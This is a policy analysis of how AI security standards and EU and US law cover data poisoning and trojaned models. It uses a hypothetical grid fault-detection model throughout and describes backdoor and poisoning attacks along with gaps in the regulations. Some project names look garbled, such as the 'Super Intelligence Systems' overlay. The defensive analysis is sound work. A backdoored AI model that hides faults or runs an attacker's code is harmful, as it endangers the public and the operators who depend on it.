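ISO and IEC published guidance on attacks against AI, ISO/IEC 27090, in October 2026 after four years of work. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a consultancy's commentary, reports that the standard covers at least a dozen threats, with about a page of advice on each. Each entry describes the attack, its possible consequences, and ways to detect and mitigate it. The entry on poisoning covers models as well as data, which makes it broader than ETSI's definition.

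The standard offers guidance but sets no requirements that an auditor could certify against, so its grade is "named". It could still make the general standards more effective. One annex maps attacks to the assets they affect and to the stages of a model's life. A utility that already keeps an asset inventory under ISO/IEC 27001 could use this mapping to see that the inventory should include training data. Another annex covers federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Utilities might well want to share their experience of rare faults this way, but any participant could then poison the shared model.

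IsecT criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders while largely ignoring accidents and insiders. Both omissions matter for infrastructure. The mislabelled recordings that Ozbek and colleagues tested do the same damage whether a saboteur or a careless engineer adds them, and a contractor who labels the vendor's recordings can poison them without breaking in.

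### The joint guidance for operational technology

ETSI and ISO wrote for every industry, while the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is specifically for operators of industrial equipment. It lists ETSI's TS 104 223 among the leading technical standards for AI security but leaves operators to decide whether it suits their plants.

The guidance names data poisoning twice, both times in passing. In a list of data problems, the agencies recommend protection against "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning". They also give it as an example of an attack that operators should include in their threat models. The guidance does not mention trojans, and it gets the grade "named".

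The guidance's broader recommendations would do more to protect against a corrupted model than either mention. The agencies advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job. Using one instead of AI is the only certain way to avoid a trojan in the model. Operators that choose AI should test the system away from the live plant, keep an inventory of AI components, log their inputs and outputs, and set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. They should send data out of the plant to the model without giving the model a permanent connection back in. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

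Some of this advice assumes that a model's errors will be visible. The agencies want a human to review important decisions, but if the feeder model reports "no fault", there is no decision for anyone to review. One missed fault would not trigger a threshold on the model's accuracy either. The suggestion that staff check the model against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, is more promising because it doesn't rely on the model's output.

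The guidance includes a fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The operator wants to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The assessment's security requirements are to protect the collected data and log any access or changes, which would help against an intruder in the archive. But the only risk it lists is that a faulty prediction could lead to replacing equipment too early. A saboteur would want the model to make the opposite mistake and classify a failing generator as healthy. The assessment also doesn't cover how the supplier trained the model.

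The agencies expect operators to demand quite a lot from vendors:

- explicit contract terms on AI features, and the ability to switch those features off
- a software bill of materials and information about the supply chain of the models, such as where the vendor hosts them
- notice if the vendor finds any sign that the AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately
- limits on the vendor's use of the plant's data
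- an answer on whether the product can run on site without a constant internet connection

The notice is the most useful of these because it does not depend on anyone classifying the problem as a software vulnerability. If another customer's feeder model missed a fault for no known reason, the vendor would have to warn the utility. The bill of materials is disappointing because, according to a footnote, its minimum contents are the same for AI software as for any other software. A vendor could therefore supply a complete one without listing any training datasets. The agencies also point to a G7 paper that discusses additional elements for AI.

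In one paragraph, the agencies tell operators to add data poisoning to their threat models, then advise them to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data". Frequent retraining is a sensible remedy for drift, but the attacker in the experiments by Kravchik and colleagues used it to teach a detector to accept false tank levels. The agencies do not suggest holding back new data until someone has compared it with an independent source.

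### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST has three documents in progress that could matter here. The first to appear was *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft from December 2025. It adapts NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that a well-run security programme should achieve, to organisations that use AI or face attacks that use it.

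NIST's draft Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first concerns corrupted models. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* notes that its examples include power grids that use AI to balance loads. A law firm's summary, Borden Ladner Gervais' *NIST Issues Draft Of Cybersecurity Framework Profile For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists checks on data provenance among the safeguards.

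The profile's format limits what it can achieve, however strongly it is worded, because it assigns priorities to outcomes and adds considerations for AI but lets each organisation decide how to reach those outcomes. An inspector could ask a utility whether it had considered the provenance of its training data, but could not fail the utility for doing so badly.

Comments on the draft Cyber AI Profile closed on 30 January 2026. According to NIST, participants at a workshop that month raised the need for a consistent AI taxonomy, the range of ways to attack AI systems, and the stability of the profile over time. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026), the full account of the January workshop, came out in August. NIST had planned to release the next draft during 2026, but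 in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as reviewing comments.

### The overlay for predictive models

NIST's overlays will probably be more concrete, because each one selects controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue and adapts them to a particular kind of AI. NIST plans separate volumes for predictive models, generative models, AI developers and AI agents. So far it has published only an annotated outline of the volume on predictive models, which it prepared for the January workshop (NIST, 2026).

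Its two use cases are screening job applicants and predictive maintenance. In the second, a model analyses sensor data, predicts failures and issues work orders automatically, and the organisation then updates the model based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. Maintenance records become training labels, so anyone who can edit them can poison the model. This loop can also hide mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that a pump is healthy, nobody opens the pump, and the records seem to confirm the prediction until the pump breaks.

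The outline details eleven controls, two of which would fix weaknesses in the general standards. The baseline configuration control would have the organisation record data pipelines and model settings along with ordinary software. The impact analysis control would have it examine how a change affects the model's behaviour, because NIST recognises that minor changes can have large effects. A utility that followed both would probably notice an update that changed only the model's weights. Such an update can escape the electricity sector's change rules.

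But NIST has not changed the wording of any requirement. For all eleven controls, it adds to the "discussion", the part of an SP 800-53 control that explains the requirement without extending it. It also suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses. An auditor who held a utility strictly to the requirements could ignore nearly everything NIST has added about AI.

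NIST also leaves the quality threshold to the organisation, suggesting that it define acceptable levels of trust in its training data and not deploy a model that falls short of them. An inspector could check whether a utility met its own threshold, but could not judge whether that threshold was adequate.

### Backdoor poisoning in the outline

For each control, the outline gives identifiers from the taxonomy that Vassilev and colleagues wrote for NIST (2025). Grouped by attack, they look like this:

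| Attack | Identifiers | Controls marked with them |
|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | .013 | Least privilege; developer threat modelling |
| Targeted poisoning | .024 | Baseline configuration; vulnerability scanning |
| Backdoor poisoning | .021, .023 | None |
| Model poisoning | .011, .026, .051 | Least privilege; baseline configuration; vulnerability scanning; developer threat modelling; detection of unauthorised commands |
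| Evasion | .022 | Impact analysis; developer threat modelling; quality metrics; reuse of threat information |
| Supply-chain attacks in general | .05 | Developer threat modelling |
| Extraction of private data or of the model | .03 to .034 | Denial-of-service monitoring; prevention of data theft; real-time monitoring |

The outline seems to omit backdoor poisoning. Five of its eleven controls carry an identifier for model poisoning, in which an attacker can plant a trojan by editing the model's weights. But none carries the identifiers for a trojan planted through training data, which is how Jean and Kuniyilh attacked a fault detector very like the feeder model.

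This may well be an oversight, and the identifiers look provisional in other places too. The discussion of real-time monitoring mentions attempts to poison a model, but its only identifier is for model theft. The discussion of quality metrics is mostly about trust in training data, but the control is marked for evasion. The monitoring text also assumes that automated tools can identify poisoning attempts, which is optimistic given how detectors have performed in tests.

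NIST calls its list of controls "not complete" and names 48 more that it may add. The most valuable is SR-04, the provenance control missing from NIST's standard baselines. If the final overlay includes SR-04, operators who adopt the overlay will have to apply it. The 48 also include integrity checks, restriction of inputs to trusted sources, and fail-safe procedures, which could support an independent relay.

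### Whether moderate impact suits infrastructure

The outline assumes that the AI system is rated moderate-impact and that the organisation has already implemented the matching SP 800-53 baseline. Under the federal rating scheme, the compromise of a moderate-impact system would cause serious harm, but not death or life-threatening injury. A system whose compromise could cause either is rated high-impact.

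A moderate rating is fair for a maintenance model at a pumping station with spare pumps. It is too low for the feeder model, which opens switches, because a live line across a road can kill someone. A utility would have to rate that system as high and work out for itself how the AI guidance fits with the stricter baseline.

The overlay may include refinements of a control without the control itself, on the assumption that the organisation already has it. A small waterworks probably does not. If it adopted only the overlay, it could have advice on tailoring vulnerability scans to machine learning without having any scans in place. The outline also does not mention operational technology.

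NIST plans to reconsider the assumption and has asked for alternatives. One would be to start from what the model can do, as TR 5469 does for functional safety. A model that only produces work orders, one that advises an operator and one that opens a breaker would then need different controls, even if the same utility owned all three.

The project is running late. NIST planned to release a public draft in late 2025, then in January moved the date to between April and June 2026. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists no draft after the January outline. NIST changed the project's short name from COSAiS to COSIS in the page's latest entry, dated 20 October. It hopes to finish all the volumes in 2027 if it has the resources. The volume on AI developers matters most for the feeder model because most of the danger lies with the vendor.

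### A profile for critical infrastructure

In April 2026, NIST also started work on a document specifically for infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a two-page concept note, proposes adapting NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to industrial control systems, including old equipment and widely scattered sites. If this succeeds, the profile would address the complaint by CISA and its partners that AI standards are geared to office IT.

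The note does not mention poisoning or trojans, but it stresses a "heightened need for adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages". Those stages include training, so this general wording covers both attacks. The note's examples of trustworthy systems are encouraging and include a diagnostic assistant that uses an AI bill of materials to make its recommendations traceable, and autonomous robots with redundant safety systems and predictable fail-safe controllers. The profile would also help operators turn their needs into requirements that suppliers can act on, which small utilities often lack the expertise to do.

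Sheh and Stanley ask the industry which existing policies need reinterpreting before they make sense for AI. Change control would be a good place to start, since many utilities would record only a new version number when they retrain a model.

### Arguments over voluntary guidance

None of these documents binds a private operator, which has some advantages while the methods are still changing. Detectors in the TrojAI programme often worked on one set of models and failed on the next, so a regulator that had made an early detector compulsory would have committed operators to a poor test. ETSI took less than a year to turn a national code into a European standard, whereas IEC 61508 has kept the same edition since 2010. A voluntary document can also apply where a regulator has no authority. For example, FERC cannot impose rules on the feeder model, but the model's vendor could adopt EN 304 223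 now.

Guidance can also gain some force even when no law requires following it. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a law firm's analysis, suggests that regulators, federal agencies and people suing after an incident may use the Cyber AI Profile to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Ladkin makes a similar point about IEC documents. A vendor's lawyers might therefore recommend keeping records that no statute requires.

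Legal liability puts much less pressure on vendors to prevent trojans than to prevent most other security failures. A ransomware victim knows it has been attacked and can sue whoever was careless. If a trojan makes a utility's feeder model miss a fault, the utility will probably blame ordinary model error, and no court will examine the vendor's records. The vendors with the worst practices would also be the least likely to have records that could expose them.

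The market doesn't correct this either, because a vendor that documents its data and keeps old versions has higher costs than one that doesn't, and the buyer can't see any difference between the two models. NIST lets organisations borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to them. A large utility with a security department will borrow many, but a small one that most needs help may borrow none without anyone knowing, because it doesn't have to report its choice.

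Nor is voluntary work always quick, as the delays to NIST's overlay show.

Each side has a point about a different measure. Tests for trojans are unreliable and still improving, so they belong in guidance that NIST or ETSI can revise. Documenting where training data came from is an established practice, and ETSI has already written most of the wording a rule would need. A regulator could extend that wording from public data to private data and pre-trained components, make the source and date compulsory, and apply the rule to every vendor that supplies a model for physical equipment. The feeder model's vendor could comply with a few days' work if whoever trained the model's pre-trained component had also kept records.

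## European Union law

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) explicitly mentions data poisoning and, unlike the ETSI and NIST documents, is binding. It entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for most infrastructure models apply only from December 2027. It overlaps with the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), which sets security requirements for connected products, and the NIS2 Directive, which sets them for organisations that provide important services.

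### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their security must include, "where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks". The European Commission's *Article 15* lists data poisoning (manipulation of the training data), model poisoning (manipulation of pre-trained components), evasion, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

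The duty falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The vendor is the provider of the feeder model. The utility is a "deployer" and does not have to show that the training data was clean.

Under this qualifier, the vendor could reasonably argue that a trojan scan is not appropriate because no reliable scanner exists for models that take voltages as input. It could also argue that it need not check its simulated faults because it generated them itself, which is harder to judge. Article 15 gets the grade "named" because two inspectors could disagree about either argument.

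Its wording also fits some ways of corrupting the feeder model better than others.

| How the feeder model became corrupted | Wording in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Someone poisoned a public or purchased dataset | Named as data poisoning |
| Someone altered stored recordings, or falsified a sensor before retraining | Named as data poisoning |
| The pre-trained component contained a trojan | Named as model poisoning |
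| An intruder changed the training code or the finished weights | General duty to resist attempts to alter the system |
| A labelling contractor misused permission to edit the data | Doubtful, because the general duty concerns "unauthorised third parties" |
| An engineer mislabelled attack recordings by mistake | Separate rules on data quality |

Article 15 also requires the vendor to declare the model's accuracy in the instructions for use. The vendor would correctly declare 96%, but the utility could not tell from this figure how the model behaves on triggered inputs.

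The Act's documentation rules may help more. The technical file for a high-risk system has to describe where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. An inspector can check that these descriptions exist, although the rule does not require them to address poisoning. The vendor must also have a written agreement with the supplier of its pre-trained component, setting out the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply. Components that anyone can download under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The vendor could therefore build a small open-source fault classifier from a public repository into the feeder model without an agreement.

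### When an infrastructure model is high-risk

A model is high-risk under the Act if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. Many medical devices qualify, probably including the model that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Aircraft fall under separate aviation rules.

Machine-learning models used in power and water systems mostly fall under Annex III of the AI Act. Its entry on critical infrastructure, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), covers AI systems intended as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of electricity, gas, water and heating. The entry does not list hospitals or railways.

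The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under the next paragraph, this exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

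The provider determines a product's intended purpose, so it has some control over the first test. It has less control over the second, because calling a product an "efficiency tool" does not change what happens when the product fails.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), from May, read the infrastructure entry narrowly. The draft is not binding and is older than the new definition. Under it, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure by doing one of six things:

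- detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detecting maintenance needs that would directly create such a risk if neglected
- preventing physical harm
- controlling or limiting it
- reducing its consequences, for example through a safe stop
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

The Commission considers a model high-risk under the infrastructure entry only if a member state has formally identified its user as a critical entity under Directive 2022/2557, a condition the entry does not spell out. The same trojaned model could therefore be high-risk at a large utility and unregulated at a small one.

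A vendor may not know which of its customers are listed as critical entities, since they do not have to disclose it. The Commission suggests that a critical entity can require compliance in its tender without explaining why. This works for a large buyer, but a smaller one may find that the vendor's manual excludes high-risk uses. If that buyer used the model to protect people anyway, it could become the provider and take on the Article 15 duty for training data it has never seen. The original vendor would normally have to hand over documentation and provide access for testing, but the Omnibus exempts a vendor that clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one.

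The Act also has a general exemption, Article 6(3), for systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk, such as those that do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), this exemption will probably be of little use to infrastructure companies, because a system that directly protects a plant does more than a preparatory task. Adding a human supervisor doesn't remove the high-risk classification either.

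### The feeder model and a forecasting version

On the few feeders where the feeder model opens a switch, it directly limits physical harm, so it is high-risk if the utility counts as critical. However, the European Commission says that anyone classifying a component should consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A vendor could therefore argue that the overcurrent relay is such a backup, so the model is not high-risk and the duty to address poisoning does not apply.

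That has some merit where the relay would catch the same fault. But a line lying on dry asphalt may draw too little current to trip the relay, and the model could then be the only automatic protection. The vendor would need to compare the relay and the model fault by fault, and the presence of a relay should not be enough to decide the question.

On the other feeders, the model only reports to the control room. It fits two examples from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a website that helps companies apply the Act, but only one of them is high-risk. That example is a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown. The other detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check, and is not high-risk because it merely "enriches" the decision.

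In another example, a system warns the control room of likely outages so that the operator can switch loads. The Service Desk considers it low-risk, partly because a false warning would not create an outage. But the feeder model's trojan suppresses warnings, and the example doesn't cover what happens when an operator relies on the system and gets no warning. The definition now in force is more helpful because it is based on whether a failure would endanger people. If operators depend on the model to find fallen lines, it should count as a safety component even when a human opens the switch.

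The Service Desk excludes models that only forecast demand, reasoning that other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals, although it accepts that errors could affect grid stability and electricity supply. It considers the link between the model and any harm too indirect.

This fits the simulations by Chen and colleagues, in which trojaned solar power forecasts mostly cost money. It fits less well where a hospital or water plant depends on the power supply. A lawyer could argue that such a forecast meets the new failure test, but the more natural reading is that the failure itself must endanger people, without a long chain of other things going wrong. Article 15 would then not apply to the forecasting version, however badly an attacker had poisoned it.

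The status of maintenance models is similarly uncertain. Detecting worn parts is one of the six safety functions, but the Commission's examples exclude predictive maintenance for gas pipelines and roads where other safeguards still work. A pump-maintenance model at a plant with spare pumps and independent alarms would probably be excluded too.

According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026. The guidelines could resolve the conflict between the two grid examples with a test based on what a missed warning would cause.

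### Models used solely for cybersecurity

The AI Act distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components, and its infrastructure entry does not cover components used only for cybersecurity. The Service Desk gives the example of a model that monitors a power grid's communication network for signs of intrusion and alerts security staff. The model runs independently of the systems that control the grid.

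The exclusion could also cover detectors like the one Kravchik and colleagues poisoned. Article 15 would not apply to such a detector if the vendor sold it only as a security tool. The classification would change if operators also used it to notice an overflowing tank, whatever the cause, because the detector would then have a direct safety role.

The draft also says that components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties should not count as safety components. This exclusion is harder to follow, because the Service Desk lists cameras and radar that guard a power site's perimeter as high-risk, and intruders at a substation are third parties in the ordinary sense.

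A sensible reason to keep security tools out of the high-risk class is that vendors update them constantly as attacks change, and repeating a full conformity process each time could leave plants with outdated protection. The drawback is that a poisoned intrusion detector may hide an attack that causes physical damage. The CRA partly makes up for this by putting intrusion detection systems in a class of important products that need a stricter assessment, though it does not mention poisoning.

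### prEN 18282 and self-assessment

Before selling a high-risk feeder model, the vendor has to show that the model meets Article 15. The Omnibus confirms that, among the Annex III systems, only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor. The vendor therefore assesses its own model, compiles the technical file and signs a declaration. National authorities can later inspect the file and impose fines.

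The vendor could rely on a harmonised standard for this work. A joint committee of CENELEC and its sister body CEN is preparing the one for Article 15(5), a draft numbered prEN 18282. Its May 2026 text has separate clauses on data poisoning and model poisoning, each divided into the five tasks in the Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Other clauses cover tests of resistance to poisoning and acceptance criteria. The draft also specifies events in a system's life that trigger new tests, which matters for a model that the vendor retrains every year.

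The standard comes closer to being a binding rule in the top coverage grade than any other document discussed so far. According to its scope, it provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. If these include a stated test and a pass mark, two inspectors could reach the same verdict on the same evidence. If they only require the vendor to choose a suitable test, the standard would stay in the "named" grade.

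One of the draft's principles lets a vendor replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure, provided it justifies the choice in the technical file. This is realistic given the state of trojan detection. It would also let the feeder model's vendor, who has never seen the training data of its pre-trained component, offer a signature check in place of a trojan test. With no outside assessor, the substitution might go unquestioned for years.

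National standards bodies could comment on the draft from 15 May to 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). To publish AI standards faster, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that a draft with a positive result at this stage could skip the final vote, in which case comments would have to wait for the next version. If they use this procedure for prEN 18282, they could publish the first edition with the poisoning test unchanged, even if a country had commented that the test was too weak.

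Vendors would gain a presumption of conformity only once the Commission had cited the published standard in the Official Journal.

### The dates now in force

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. The Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements will apply soon after the first group of these duties, based on the date given by Hannes Snellman.

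| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for Annex III systems, including the feeder model |
| 11 December 2027 | The CRA's main requirements |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk systems under Annex I, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Older systems used by private operators have no such deadline. If the vendor puts the feeder model on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the vendor significantly changes the design. The rule covers a system's type and model, so one lawful sale in November 2027 would let the vendor keep selling units of the same design without meeting those duties.

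Whether Article 15 applies to a model that the vendor retrains every year depends on what "design" means. The vendor could argue that retraining changes only the model's parameters, not its architecture or purpose. An authority could answer that in machine learning the training data largely determines what the product does, as TR 5469 recognises. The authority's argument is better in engineering terms, but the Omnibus doesn't mention retraining. If the vendor's reading prevailed, an attacker could poison the model at its 2029 retraining and Article 15 would still not apply.

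The Commission could close this gap by stating that retraining on new data counts as a significant change when it can alter a safety function. Counting all retraining as significant would discourage vendors from correcting drift. A utility that buys a system before the deadline can also write the Article 15 duties into its contract.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Regulation 2024/2847, applies to "products with digital elements", which include routers, industrial controllers and much ordinary software. The manufacturer must assess the product's risks and design, develop and produce it with an appropriate level of security. The product must protect the integrity of its data, programs and settings and, according to Mondaq, protect against unauthorised access. The manufacturer must also handle vulnerabilities, supply security updates and keep a software bill of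 materials.

The integrity requirement covers the feeder model's weights once they are in the product, so it would apply if an intruder replaced them at the substation. The product neither stores nor processes the training recordings, which are on the vendor's computers, so an inspector concerned with the recordings would have to rely on the broader duty to develop the product securely.

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers poisoned data and trojaned components only in general terms. It requires manufacturers to take care that third-party components, including free ones, do not compromise the product's security. This duty is the CRA's strongest basis for checking a pre-trained component. But a manufacturer could decide that checking for known vulnerabilities is enough, and that check would miss an undiscovered trojan.

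### Can CRA compliance stand in for poisoning measures?

A high-risk model that is also a connected product would fall under both the AI Act and the CRA. To avoid checking it twice, Article 12 of the CRA lets a manufacturer meet the AI Act's cybersecurity duty by complying with the CRA. The text, reproduced by Prighter, sets three conditions: the product must meet the CRA's essential requirements for products, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities must meet the CRA's essential requirements for those processes, and the declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. The Omnibus copied this rule into the AI Act as Article 42(3). The manufacturer must still meet the AI Act's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

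CENELEC's draft amendment to EN IEC 62443-4-2 could become part of this route if the Commission cited it for that purpose. A manufacturer that followed it would then gain a presumption of conformity with the CRA requirements it covers. The feeder model's vendor could pass the amendment's checks with the trojan in place, add procedures for vulnerabilities and updates, and sign a declaration that the product also meets the security level of Article 15, without anyone having examined the training data.

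The argument that meeting the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) also satisfies the AI Act's cybersecurity duty rests on the CRA being the more detailed law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the CRA gives technical content to the AI Act's open-ended term "cybersecurity". It summarises Article 12 of the CRA as treating the AI Act duty as fulfilled when the product meets those requirements. A manufacturer that took this summary literally could stop after meeting the first two of Article 12's conditions.

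The third condition is the main argument against this. Article 15 includes measures against data and model poisoning where they are appropriate, so a declaration that ignored them would not demonstrate the required level of cybersecurity. Recital 77 also supports this argument, since it states that the CRA risk assessment of a high-risk system "should consider" data poisoning. Its support is limited, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duty by itself, and a company can consider a risk without acting on it.

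Legally, a product should not pass without any measures against poisoning unless the vendor can justify leaving them out. In practice, a product without them could easily pass, because the condition refers back to a duty qualified by "where appropriate" and the vendor writes the declaration. Most products covered by both laws follow the AI Act's assessment procedure, which for the feeder model means self-assessment. The stricter CRA procedure still governs the cybersecurity requirements of products that the CRA lists as important or critical, but an outside assessor working from its general requirements might not ask about training data either.

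The Commission could fix most of this by requiring every declaration that relies on Article 12 to list the measures taken against data and model poisoning, or to explain why none are appropriate. Inspectors could quickly check that each declaration does so, and could compare the list with prEN 18282 once that standard is final. This would keep the single assessment that manufacturers want.

### NIS2 and the operator

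NIS2, Directive 2022/2555, places duties on the utility. It covers medium-sized and large organisations, and some smaller ones, in sectors including energy, transport, health and water. It also covers companies that run local electricity distribution, and in this respect it is broader than the North American CIP standards, which exclude the feeder model's network.

Article 21 requires these organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage security risks. These include risk analysis, supply-chain security, secure purchasing and maintenance of systems, access control, asset management and plans for continuing service after an incident. When choosing supply-chain measures, organisations must consider each direct supplier's vulnerabilities and the quality of its development practices. Senior managers must approve the measures and can be held liable if the organisation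 fails to comply.

NIS2 covers poisoning only through general wording. For the feeder model, the utility might send the vendor a questionnaire and receive an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a description of its access controls and a promise to report vulnerabilities. An auditor could well accept this as proportionate, but the trojan would remain in the model. Because the duty concerns direct suppliers, the organisation that trained the vendor's starting component might not come up.

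The NIS2 Directive gives utilities a good legal reason to ask vendors about training data, including for forecasting models and intrusion detectors that the AI Act leaves out. A national authority could publish a standard set of questions on datasets, pre-trained components and retraining without waiting for new legislation. Because each member state implements the directive through its own law, vendors could face different questions in each country.

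In January 2026, the Commission proposed targeted amendments to NIS2 together with a revised Cybersecurity Act, the law that governs ENISA and EU security certification. The amendments aim mainly to clarify the rules and reduce compliance work. The supply-chain part of the package focuses on suppliers from countries that the EU considers a security concern. Excluding these suppliers might stop a vendor from planting a trojan on a foreign government's orders, but it would not help if a trusted European vendor unknowingly used a poisoned dataset.

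### Simplification or specific duties

Industry's strongest argument for simpler rules is that the current ones duplicate work. The maker of a grid controller with a built-in model might have to prepare separate risk assessments for the AI Act and the CRA, then answer security questionnaires from customers subject to NIS2. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council accept that late standards and missing national bodies made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without standards, a small vendor would have had to guess which poisoning measures were "appropriate" and might have paid consultants for advice that the first official standard contradicted. The narrower definition of a safety component also means that companies don't have to treat every efficiency tool as dangerous.

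The same regulation justifies specific duties on the grounds that its high-risk requirements address risks inherent to AI, including unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack, and complement product laws without duplicating them. Several EU laws cover access control and software updates, so merging those assessments loses little. But Article 15 is the only rule compared here that names poisoning in a binding duty, and a merged assessment that follows the CRA's general wording would leave out that specific requirement.

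Delaying the requirements until prEN 18282 is finished could give vendors a better test than they would have devised alone. But the exemption for older systems benefits vendors that sell a model just before the deadline, possibly with no record of its training data. The EU could have delayed only the technical measures and kept the original date for recording datasets and pre-trained components. Vendors can keep these records without a finished standard, and the records are hard to reconstruct years later.

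## Incident reporting and vulnerability disclosure

If the utility found the trojan in its feeder model, the vendor's other customers would need to know quickly. In the United States, a warning could come through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 law that will require infrastructure companies to report serious incidents to CISA. The requirement won't take effect until CISA finalizes its rule, which it has not yet done.

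### The status of the CIRCIA rule

CISA proposed the CIRCIA rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 legal deadline to finish it (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). The final text went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 11 November (MeriTalk, *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form*, 2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily.

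CISA estimates that the proposed CIRCIA rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). They would have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

The proposed CIRCIA rule (Federal Register, 2024) would cover any organisation in a critical sector that is too large to count as a small business, and some smaller ones. It would cover an electricity company of any size that already has to report security incidents under the CIP standards or file disturbance reports with the Department of Energy. A large utility would therefore have to report incidents on its local feeders too. CIP-008, the CIP standard for incident reporting, doesn't cover the feeder model because the CIP standards apply only to the bulk power system. The CIRCIA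 proposal also isn't limited to systems its owner considers critical, so it could cover a forecasting model that doesn't meet the CIP standards' 15-minute test.

### Three events under the proposed rule

A cyber incident, in the proposal, is an occurrence that actually jeopardises an information system or the information on it, without lawful authority. Industrial controllers count as information systems. The incident is reportable if it leads to at least one of four impacts:

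- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of operations
- a disruption of business or industrial operations, or of the delivery of goods or services
- unauthorised access made possible by a compromised supply chain or outside service provider

Suppose first that someone finds poisoned data before training. If the data came from a public dataset, nothing has happened to the utility's systems. In a summary of the proposal, CISA (2024) describes a similar case as unlikely to be reportable, in which antivirus software quarantines malicious software before it can run. If an intruder instead edited recordings in the utility's own historian, CISA would treat the change as a loss of integrity, and whether the loss was "substantial" would depend on its type, volume, impact and duration. Forty altered recordings among millions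 is a small volume. But an outsider's persistent access to the historian would normally be reportable anyway as a loss of confidentiality, so CISA might learn of the poisoning as a detail in a report about the break-in.

The hardest case is a trojan that the utility finds in the working feeder model before it has done any harm. The proposal excludes incidents that create an imminent risk but have no actual impact, and the utility's lawyer would say that this covers an unused trojan. However, CISA's examples of a serious safety impact include an incident that noticeably increases the potential for a release of hazardous material, so the added danger itself counts as the impact. If the model is a feeder's only automatic protection against a downed line on dry asphalt, a trojan that hides the fault has arguably already made the feeder less safe.

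The transmission version is easier to classify. CISA expects an incident to qualify if it "compromised or disrupted" a bulk electric system computer that performs a reliability task, so a compromise is enough even if it has not yet caused a disruption.

The supply-chain impact fits both versions poorly because it requires unauthorised access. The proposal defines a supply chain compromise broadly enough to include one at any point in a system's life, and CISA does not require the resulting access to cause serious damage. But CISA's example is a tampered software update that lets someone into a business system, whereas the feeder model only gives a wrong answer when the trigger appears. The agents that Hu and colleagues trained would fit much better, because they downloaded and ran an attacker's script.

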